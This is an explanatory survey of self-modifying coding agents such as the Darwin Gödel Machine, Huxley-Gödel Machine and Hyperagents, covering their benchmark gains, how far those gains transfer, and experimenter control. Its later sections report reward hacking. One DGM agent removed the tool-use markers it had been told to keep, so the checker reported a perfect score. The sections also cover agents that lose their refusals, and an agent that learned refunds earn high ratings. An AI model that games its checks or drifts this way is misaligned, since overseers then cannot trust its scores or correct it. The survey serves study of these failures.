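Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench is good evidence for this, and it did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent is much weaker evidence, since it gained little more than one point with either Claude model.

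### What changed in the code

The best SWE-bench agent resulted from six successive changes to the first agent's code. Two of them improved the file editor. One let the agent view a chosen range of lines. The other, introduced by agent 24, replaced the overwrite command, which had required the model to write out all 1,000 lines of a 1,000-line file to change one of them. The new command replaces a given piece of text with another. It works only if the old text occurs exactly once, which prevents it from changing the wrong place. Many later agents descended from agent 24.

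Another tool began as a check on the agent's patches, the sets of code changes it submits as solutions. If a patch was empty or altered only test files, the agent tried again, up to three attempts. A later change had the agent collect several valid patches, run the project's existing tests on each and submit the best. The last change showed the model its previous attempts and their test results before it tried again.

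People had already written some parts of this procedure into the first agent's code, including functions for scoring test reports and choosing between tied patches, but the agent's main procedure did not call them. The final agent could also make three attempts at each problem where the first agent made one, so it used more computing per problem, and some of its higher score may come from the extra attempts.

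The winning lineage did not improve at every step. At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later outscored every earlier agent. A rule that always chose the best agent would have passed over these two. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes such agents as stepping stones to later breakthroughs in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The archive does let a lineage cross a fitness valley this way, but with so few test problems, a small drop in score could also be chance.

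### What the agents could not change

The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and control code, but not the weights of the language models, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive. In the released code for the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the outer loop, which applies those rules, is in a separate file from the coding agent. Zhang and colleagues kept the loop fixed because evolving it might have required exponentially more computing.

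The step in which o1 writes the instructions was also fixed, so no lineage could stop the requests for new features, whereas Hintze's language models could disable their own mutation. But the fixed step also kept the agents from learning to choose better changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM by making the part that generates new agents editable too.

Fixed tests can still fail to measure what the experimenter wants. In a side experiment on agents that falsely reported using tools, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on.

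### STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA

Three earlier systems also used language models to rewrite the code around them. They differ from the DGM mainly in which version makes the next change:

| System | What it rewrites | What makes the next change |
|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | A short program that improves other programs | The latest version |
| Gödel Agent (2024) | Its own code while running | The current version |
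| SICA (2025) | Its whole codebase | The best version so far |
| DGM (2025) | Its whole codebase | Any archived version, chosen by weighted lottery |

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

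$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score of an improver's solutions to a set of problems. STOP therefore measures how well an improver improves other programs, whereas the DGM uses an agent's coding scores to estimate how well it can modify agents.

With GPT-4, STOP's average results rose over one to three rounds on the problem of finding a hidden rule in noisy data. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other problems, including a logic problem called 3-SAT, where it scored 75.1% compared with the original's 21.2%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. STOP keeps only one improver, so a bad rewrite can damage every later version.

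*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that changes its own code in the computer's memory while running. On MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, the system scored 64.2% with GPT-3.5, compared with 28.0% for the step-by-step prompting it started from. A version without restrictions reached 90.6%, mainly by calling stronger models such as GPT-4o.

In 100 trials on the same test, Gödel Agent's performance dropped temporarily in 92 and ended below the starting level in 14. Another four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. In the DGM, a child with this kind of damage never enters the archive, and its parent remains available.

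SICA is the system closest to the DGM. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let the best agent so far make each change. Half of an agent's rating came from benchmark scores, a quarter from cost and a quarter from speed. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total, performance on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, though it fell to 27% one iteration before the peak.

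A five-minute limit per problem probably lowered SICA's initial score, and much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first suggestion could harm a whole run. The DGM variant that always chose the best parent was meant to imitate SICA's rule. It scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, which suggests that drawing parents from the whole archive helps.

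### How the scores have aged

The DGM's 50.0% score dates from spring 2025 and depends on a 2024 language model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later results on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, and a 2026 system built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 78.3%. The systems use different models, so the scores do not show which method of self-modification works best.

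Newer models have improved scores more than evolved scaffolds have. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), dated September 1, seven models scored at least 95%, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. All seven used Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that people had designed to be simple. A high score also does not guarantee that a project would accept the code. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed AI-written patches and would not merge many of those that passed the tests.

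Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may make some scaffold engineering unnecessary on current benchmarks, but they expect external memory and parallel work to remain useful for harder tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that evolved scaffolds can overfit their test problems and may do no better than giving the model more computing power for each problem. In Zhou's experiments with text-based games, a model that rewrote its scaffold gained 39.3 points on BabyAI, a set of moderately difficult tasks, but did not improve on NLE, a game beyond the model's ability.

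## Do agents that rewrite themselves get better at rewriting?

A self-modifying agent can get better at its task, at producing improved agents, or both. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) measures only task performance, and Zhang and colleagues assume that coding skill carries over to self-modification. However, one agent might gain a tool that helps with web projects but not with self-modification, while another might learn to review its past failures, which improves only the agents it later produces. Selection can favor this reviewing habit only through the scores of the agent's descendants, as it does with an inherited mutation rate.

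### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this assumption against the family trees of completed runs. For each agent, they compared its own score with the highest score among its descendants. They also tried another predictor, the results of the agent's clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. To avoid predicting a result from itself, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained the best descendant. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction:

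| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, as in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, as in the DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Results of the clade, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, not far above 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM, though its lead on Polyglot grows. An agent's own score therefore has some, but weak, predictive value. The correlations also depend partly on which agents each search expanded most, because an agent with more descendants is more likely to have a high-scoring one.

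The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by their clades. If U(a′) is the true success rate of agent a′, the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is the success rate expected of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=E\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right],\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{successes in the clade}}{\text{successes}+\text{failures in the clade}}$$

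Suppose that two agents have two children each, and that every agent has attempted ten problems:

| Agent | Solved by the agent | Solved by its children | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 and 3 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| B | 4 | 6 and 8 | 18 of 30 | 60% |

The DGM's formula would make A almost three times as likely as B to become the next parent. HGM instead draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near its estimated CMP, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is narrower for agents whose clades have had more tests, and it narrows further as the budget runs out. If A and B were the only candidates at the start of a run, B would become the parent more than nine times in ten.

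HGM also separates testing from reproduction. It tests one agent on one problem at a time, favoring agents that have done well, and makes a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents. If each agent were tested 60 times, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. In their setting, the machine has one parent and one child and must choose which to modify next. It can never return to agents outside the chosen one's clade, so each option's CMP equals the expected final result of choosing it, and the machine only has to pick the option with the higher CMP.

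The theorem's assumptions remove much of what makes a real Gödel machine difficult. It assumes that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable, each modification uses one unit of a known budget, and only the final agent's performance counts. The theorem also doesn't bound the error in HGM's estimate of CMP. HGM averages past results, whereas the true CMP is the expected maximum over a clade that is still growing. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use clades as a guide, but it doesn't guarantee that HGM behaves like a Gödel machine.

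In the experiments, HGM, the DGM and SICA started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests each:

| | SWE-bench, 60 problems | Polyglot | Processor time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 hours |

HGM solved only two more SWE-bench problems than the DGM. It used much less processor time, but partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. In a longer run with 8,000 tests, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The resulting agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8%, on problems from another version of the benchmark that the search had never used. SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, scored 39.6% on those problems with the same model.

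Choosing better parents does not show that the parents got better at rewriting themselves. CMP measures how well an agent's descendants perform, and they inherit its tools for solving problems as well as its methods of self-modification. For example, an agent that solves 60% of problems and produces only copies of itself has a CMP of 60%. An agent that solves 10% but leads to descendants that solve 50% has a lower CMP, despite a gain of 40 percentage points.

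### A meta agent that can edit itself

Jenny Zhang, the DGM's first author, and others published *Hyperagents* in March 2026 and revised it that November. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the assigned problems, and a meta agent, which makes new agents by modifying existing ones. The meta agent replaces the DGM's fixed instruction-writing step and can edit any part of the program, including its own code.

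The researchers kept the first hyperagent simple. Its task agent passed the problem to a language model once and returned the response. Its meta agent had a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also received the earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The outer loop kept an archive and chose parents much as the DGM does.

On Polyglot, where the DGM's assumption is most plausible, the editable meta agent gave no advantage. With it, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 problems used in the search, slightly less than the DGM's rise to 38.0%.

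The researchers then turned to two tasks that differ more from editing an agent's code. In paper review, the task agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which works better by jumping than by standing tall. Each method worked on both tasks together for 100 iterations, and these are the median final scores of five runs:

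| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

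Hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions. Their lead over the hand-customized DGM was not significant on either task, so the editable meta agent roughly matched what people achieved by rewriting the DGM's instructions.

The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain in paper review. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, regardless of whether they were correct. In one run, a later version accepted 99% of papers and was correct on about 49%, so an agent could score about 0.5 by giving the same readable answer every time. The rise from about 0.5 to 0.710 is better evidence of skill at the task. The formatting failure could also hold back progress on the robot task, because an agent had to pass a short initial test on both tasks to receive a full evaluation.

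Still, the versions with a fixed meta agent had 100 iterations to correct the format, and most of their runs never did. Meta agents that could change themselves built tools to diagnose such problems. They began to record scores across generations, keep notes on what had worked, and check whether the task agent was giving nearly the same answer to everything. In one case, a meta agent noted that its reviewer had become too lenient and rewrote the criteria for rejecting a paper.

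### Moving the meta agent to a new task

To measure skill at improvement directly, *Hyperagents* defines a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts with task agent A and makes up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed. If E is the score on the test problems, then

$$\mathrm{imp@}k=\max_{A'\in\{A_1,\dots,A_k\}}E(A')-E(A)$$

In practice, the researchers pick the new agent that scores highest on separate validation problems, then subtract the test score of the starting agent, A, from the new agent's test score. If A scores 0.10 and the chosen agent scores 0.45, imp@k is 0.35. Because imp@k measures a gain, a meta agent gets no credit for starting with a good task agent, although a high starting score usually leaves less room to improve.

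The researchers took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robot rewards and moved it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved on them the most, giving more weight to gains in earlier generations. A child that scored 0.10 above its ancestor contributed 0.06, and a grandchild with the same lead contributed 0.036.

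A transferred hyperagent might succeed because its task agent is already better, so they also separated the two parts. They traced each program's history of code changes and removed the changes to either the task agent or the meta agent. Each combination then had 50 attempts to produce a better grader:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |
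| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |

All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, while only one of the other ten gained more than 0.19. This is the clearest evidence so far that a self-modifying system can improve how it makes agents. Agents from the hand-customized DGM did not transfer in this way, and their median imp@50 was 0.0.

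It is less clear how general the acquired skill was. The first task agent also scored zero at grading because of its answer format, a defect that the meta agents' lineages had already repaired in paper review. Fixing the format may have produced much of the gain. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that calls the model once with a detailed prompt, scored 0.670 on the same test.

When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader instead, a transferred meta agent had no such defect to fix. Over 200 iterations, it raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The meta agent could improve a working system, but by far less than one might expect from the imp@50 scores.

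The measure also counts attempts without accounting for how much computation each one uses. An evolved meta agent may call the language model more often per attempt, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation.

### Better evidence for each change

HGM changes which agent becomes a parent, but the parent still bases each modification on a single failed problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the parent more to compare. For some modifications, the parent sees its own attempts at two problems. For others, it sees how an agent from another lineage handled the same problem. Learning from another lineage resembles recombination, except that the program doesn't splice the two agents' code. The parent has to work out what the other agent did better and adapt it.

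For example, suppose a failed problem depends on five parts of the scaffold, only one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If the same fault caused a second failure, and the two problems have only two parts in common, picking between those two raises the chance to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model in which the comparisons are reliable. In their simulations, the advantage over HGM disappeared when comparisons did not make a successful repair more likely.

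With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine each had 200 tests and made 24 new agents. Liu and colleagues then tried the agents evolved on Polyglot on two other benchmarks, without further changes:

| Test | First agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
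| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The large lead on Polyglot and the positive transfer suggest that the comparisons helped, but the contribution of each kind of comparison is harder to judge. Without comparisons between lineages, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM, even though it could still compare an agent's attempts at different problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

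### Choosing changes before testing them

Because testing is expensive, researchers have also tried to judge a change from its code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, from October 2026, uses a formula whose nine inputs are the parent's success rate and eight numbers computed from the text of the proposed change. The program fits the formula to 96 tested changes, then uses it to pick one of eight new proposals at each step.

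The predictions correlated only weakly with the results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Even so, with the same number of tests, the formula's final agents averaged slightly higher than HGM's in all four comparisons. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the formula's agents averaged 87.0% and HGM's 85.1% over 12 runs with GPT-4o. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so HGM might be as good or better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two were almost equal, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

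Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed test problems from the search altogether. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

1. The current agent's language model examines the agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately in a copy of the same parent.
3. Fixed scripts discard copies that don't run or that break a required interface.
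4. The model reads the remaining versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them.
5. If this agent passes a stricter set of operational checks, it replaces the parent. Otherwise, the parent stays.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, which used 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. These are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

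| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE nearly matched the other two on the problems that had guided their searches, and it did better on benchmarks that none of the methods had used. It took 4.9 hours, compared with 15.7 for HGM and 43.2 for the DGM. The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing elsewhere, so a large gain on the problems used for selection is poor evidence of general coding ability, let alone of greater skill at self-modification.

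Without the operational checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, just below the first agent's score, and scores on the other two benchmarks fell well below their starting levels. Selecting on scores still had some value. In a single run that replaced the combining step with a test of all seven versions on 30 problems, the final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though it did worse than ELITE on the other benchmarks.

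### Better editors, but no acceleration yet

Self-improvement accelerates only if each improvement makes later ones larger or faster. An improved meta agent alone is not enough, and no experiment with these systems has shown acceleration. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Its scores leveled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly in part because the language models and the tests stayed fixed.

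The closest test let the meta agents keep changing while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from the first agent. The difference was not significant, though with only five runs per method, the statistical test could have missed a modest advantage. Both scores were also close to ProofAutoGrader's 0.670, where further gains may be harder. Still, the runs that began from the first agent had nearly closed the large gap seen after 50 attempts.

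Ren and colleagues tracked one ELITE run step by step, without showing the scores to the system. The first accepted change raised performance on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four later changes added only five points in total, and two of them lowered the score. Most of the gain therefore came from a change made by the original agent. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a better initial scaffold started at 71.7% and reached 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Its gains were larger in the middle than at the start, but they did not keep growing.

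Human researchers also designed the advances from one system to the next, including HGM's use of clades and the Mendel Gödel Machine's comparisons. Progress across these papers is therefore partly their work, and it can't count as agents speeding up their own improvement.

A direct test would compare the imp@k of meta agents from several stages of one long run, with each given the same initial task agent and computing budget. *Hyperagents* reports results for only two stages, the first meta agent and an evolved one. Showing acceleration would require at least three equally spaced stages, with a larger gain from the second to the third than from the first to the second.

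## Have evolving programs defeated the tests meant to judge them?

Self-modifying agents' gains are improvements in test scores, so they are only as meaningful as the tests. Evolving programs have repeatedly defeated such tests, either by behaving differently while being tested or by damaging the test itself.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, on how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to study only how they become less vulnerable to harmful mutations, not how they speed up by performing rewarded tasks, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster.

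After each mutation, the system paused to run the mutant alone in a separate test environment and record how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria had intended, but then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system kept them because they appeared not to replicate in the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors had once they were in the main population.

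The organisms adapted to the test as part of their environment, without any knowledge of it. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster on every input and kept those that replicated faster only on inputs the test did not use.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main population. This slowed the problem but didn't stop it, because organisms evolved that used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in the test and passing. It can then still benefit from the task in the main population, and its exact copies aren't tested because only mutations trigger a test.

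Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. He no longer had to rely on a brief sample of behavior in a separate environment.

Lehman and colleagues give no figures for this experiment. They chose it and 31 other stories from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence of how tests fail but not of how often they do.

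### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) normally evolves agents by their coding scores. It produced a similar case when Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

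Each agent attempted three SWE-bench problems and could earn up to two points on each:

- up to one point for having no false tool reports in its log
- up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model, counted only if the log had no false reports

The final score was the average over the three problems. To detect false reports, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code record each real use of a tool with special markers. A checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, since their presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call.

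Over 150 iterations, the DGM found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to five of the six possible points, without exploiting the test. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output when no tool had run.

Agent 114 earned a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, without solving the problem. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checking function reported no false tool use.

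Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but don't say by how much. Hiding the functions couldn't protect the markers, because the agent's own code wrote the markers.

### How a loophole spreads

In both cases, selection acted on a measured result, and heritable changes could affect how that result was produced. Ofria's organisms couldn't alter the test, but their responses to its inputs were heritable. Agent 114 could edit the code that supplied the evidence. Neither case required an intention to deceive, because selection favors a false high score as much as a true one.

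Lehman and colleagues describe the same problem in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other evolved programs. Write protection would have prevented the deletion, but only a better test could have ruled out the empty list.

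Once one program has found a loophole, its score helps the loophole spread. Suppose the DGM's archive holds ten agents that each solve 40% of the problems and one that scores 100% through a loophole, and none has children yet. Under its selection formula, the DGM picks the agent with the loophole 27% of the time and each of the others about 7%. If that agent's first child inherits the loophole, the chance of picking one of the two rises to 36%.

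*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way to interrupt this process. After a program passes the normal evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags can't become parents. This limits the damage from loopholes the agent recognizes, but repeated selection still favors any loophole it misses.

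### Safety losses during self-evolution

A score can also leave out something important, which selection then does nothing to preserve. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they adapt to ordinary tasks. In two of their experiments, they compared an agent's responses to requests for harmful code before and after it adapted.

One of these agents worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized its attempts as strategies. The model's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt included these strategies during the final safety test. The other experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organize an agent's calls to a language model. After 20 iterations on short programming problems, the best workflow generated three solutions and combined them into one answer. Shao and colleagues found that the combining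 step could favor the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful one.

Other researchers have found that agents can become less safe when they learn only from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless tasks and tested them on harmful ones. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tracked three small models through 500 steps of training on data the models had generated themselves.

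| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory of harmless web tasks, with GPT-4o | Successful attacks in a web browser | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Model weights | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | about 70–75% | Liu and colleagues |

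A lost refusal doesn't always lead to harm. In the experiment with coding strategies, the refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the attack success rate rose by only 20, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with the memories for all seven models on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were responsible, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Attacks on GPT-4o in a browser succeeded 37% of the time at the start, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the memories, so the content of the memories caused nearly all of the increase. They explain that memories of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but not when to refuse. In a minority of cases, however, the memories only corrected the format of an agent's output, so the agent completed a harmful task that it would previously have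 failed by accident.

The adaptation of these agents didn't include a safety test, so none of them defeated one. Only AFlow selected among variants. The other experiments changed a single agent's memory or a model's weights, so they are indirect evidence about evolving lineages like the DGM's. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful behavior in the DGM's agents, but their main experiments measured only coding performance.

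*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that small losses add up over generations. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's safety, 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, remains after 50 generations. The measured losses were less regular than in this illustration. In the self-training experiment, refusals fell fastest in the first 200 steps and later leveled off. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent whose behavior stayed stable for many rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

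In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that whoever supplies a benchmark can cause harmful changes in self-modifying agents, and that these changes often persist after the agents evolve further on clean benchmarks.

### Hidden tests and held-out tasks

Experimenters can hide a test from the programs being evaluated and still use the results for selection. They can also keep some tasks out of selection and use them only to check the final program.

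Hiding a test makes it harder for a language model to write code aimed at that test. But Ofria's organisms evolved to get past a test whose code they could never read, because the test affected which mutants survived. Using a hidden test to select among thousands of programs can therefore still produce programs that exploit its weaknesses.

There is some evidence that hidden scores can work well. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a human-designed agent rewrote the code of a simpler research agent over eight days. The research agent saw only public scores while it worked. The outer loop kept only rewrites that improved results on private data, and it accepted seven of 99.

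Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking, another name for objective hacking, on a kind of task they had not used for selection. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers put these kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the final agent in 32%, and a human-designed agent in 39%.

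Selection on a score therefore does not always increase hacking, and may even reduce it when the score is well protected. However, Srikanth and colleagues measured the decline in only one lineage and don't know which rewrites caused it. The final agent also included a patch to a faulty scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but it also means that the agent's code could affect the held-out scoring, and a harmful change could have used the same access.

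Held-out tests can reveal failures that the selection score misses. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then used held-out tests to check whether those features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed held-out ones, and more search did not reliably close the gap. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. The benchmark counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates deliberate exploitation, since an agent can also try and fail to make features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if some of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

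Adding safety to the score doesn't guarantee that the improvement will carry over to new tasks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolved coding agents to write programs that both worked and resisted known attacks. These are the gains in security over the original agent on SecRepoBench, a benchmark for secure code:

| Method | Tasks used for evolution | Held-out tasks with unfamiliar flaws |
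|---|---|---|
| DGM, with both goals combined in one score | +20.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Harmony Harness, with separate goals | +36.6 points | +20.0 points |

The DGM lost its entire gain on the unfamiliar tasks, while Harmony Harness kept more than half of its gain. But each set had only 30 tasks, so a single task changed the score by 3.3 percentage points. Harmony Harness also separates general tools from those made for a particular benchmark, so keeping the goals apart may not explain the whole difference.

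Held-out tasks can reveal the loss of a property only if they measure that property. The DGM's coding improvements carried over to another benchmark, which is good evidence that they were real, but a coding benchmark can't show whether an agent has stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Lineage records and rollback

The DGM stores each agent's code changes and test results, so a researcher can trace a suspicious score to the modification that produced it. The record for agent 114 includes the lines that removed the markers. Such records are most useful when a change is small and someone already suspects a problem. Srikanth and colleagues report that their evolved agents were complex and hard to interpret, and that the researchers couldn't tell which parts improved performance and which were unused leftovers.

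Records can also be used in selection, as in Ofria's final countermeasure. He could automate the comparison with ancestors because replication rate is easy to measure. Removing agents that had become less honest than their ancestors would first require a reliable test of honesty.

An experimenter who finds a harmful change can return to an earlier version, which undoes the change more completely than the repairs that researchers have tried. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the evolved workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, compared with 36.3% before evolution. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced unsafe behavior but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

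Deleting the coding agent's memories would restore its original behavior, because its weights never changed, but it would also delete the useful strategies. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by preventing the loss of safety during training. They identify the internal features that most affect a model's refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalize changes to them. They report that this preserved safety better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability.

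Rollback also depends on noticing the problem in time. The DGM's agents ran in isolated environments, where a bad version could do little damage before someone removed it. For an agent in use, restoring the old code doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as paying refunds.

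## When does the experimenter lose control of variation?

An experimenter can let programs decide how their offspring vary and still decide everything else. How much control remains depends on who holds six separate powers:

- setting the amount of variation, or how much offspring differ from their parents
- setting its form, or which kinds of change can occur
- inspecting variants and rejecting some before they reproduce
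- choosing parents
- defining the score
- stopping the run

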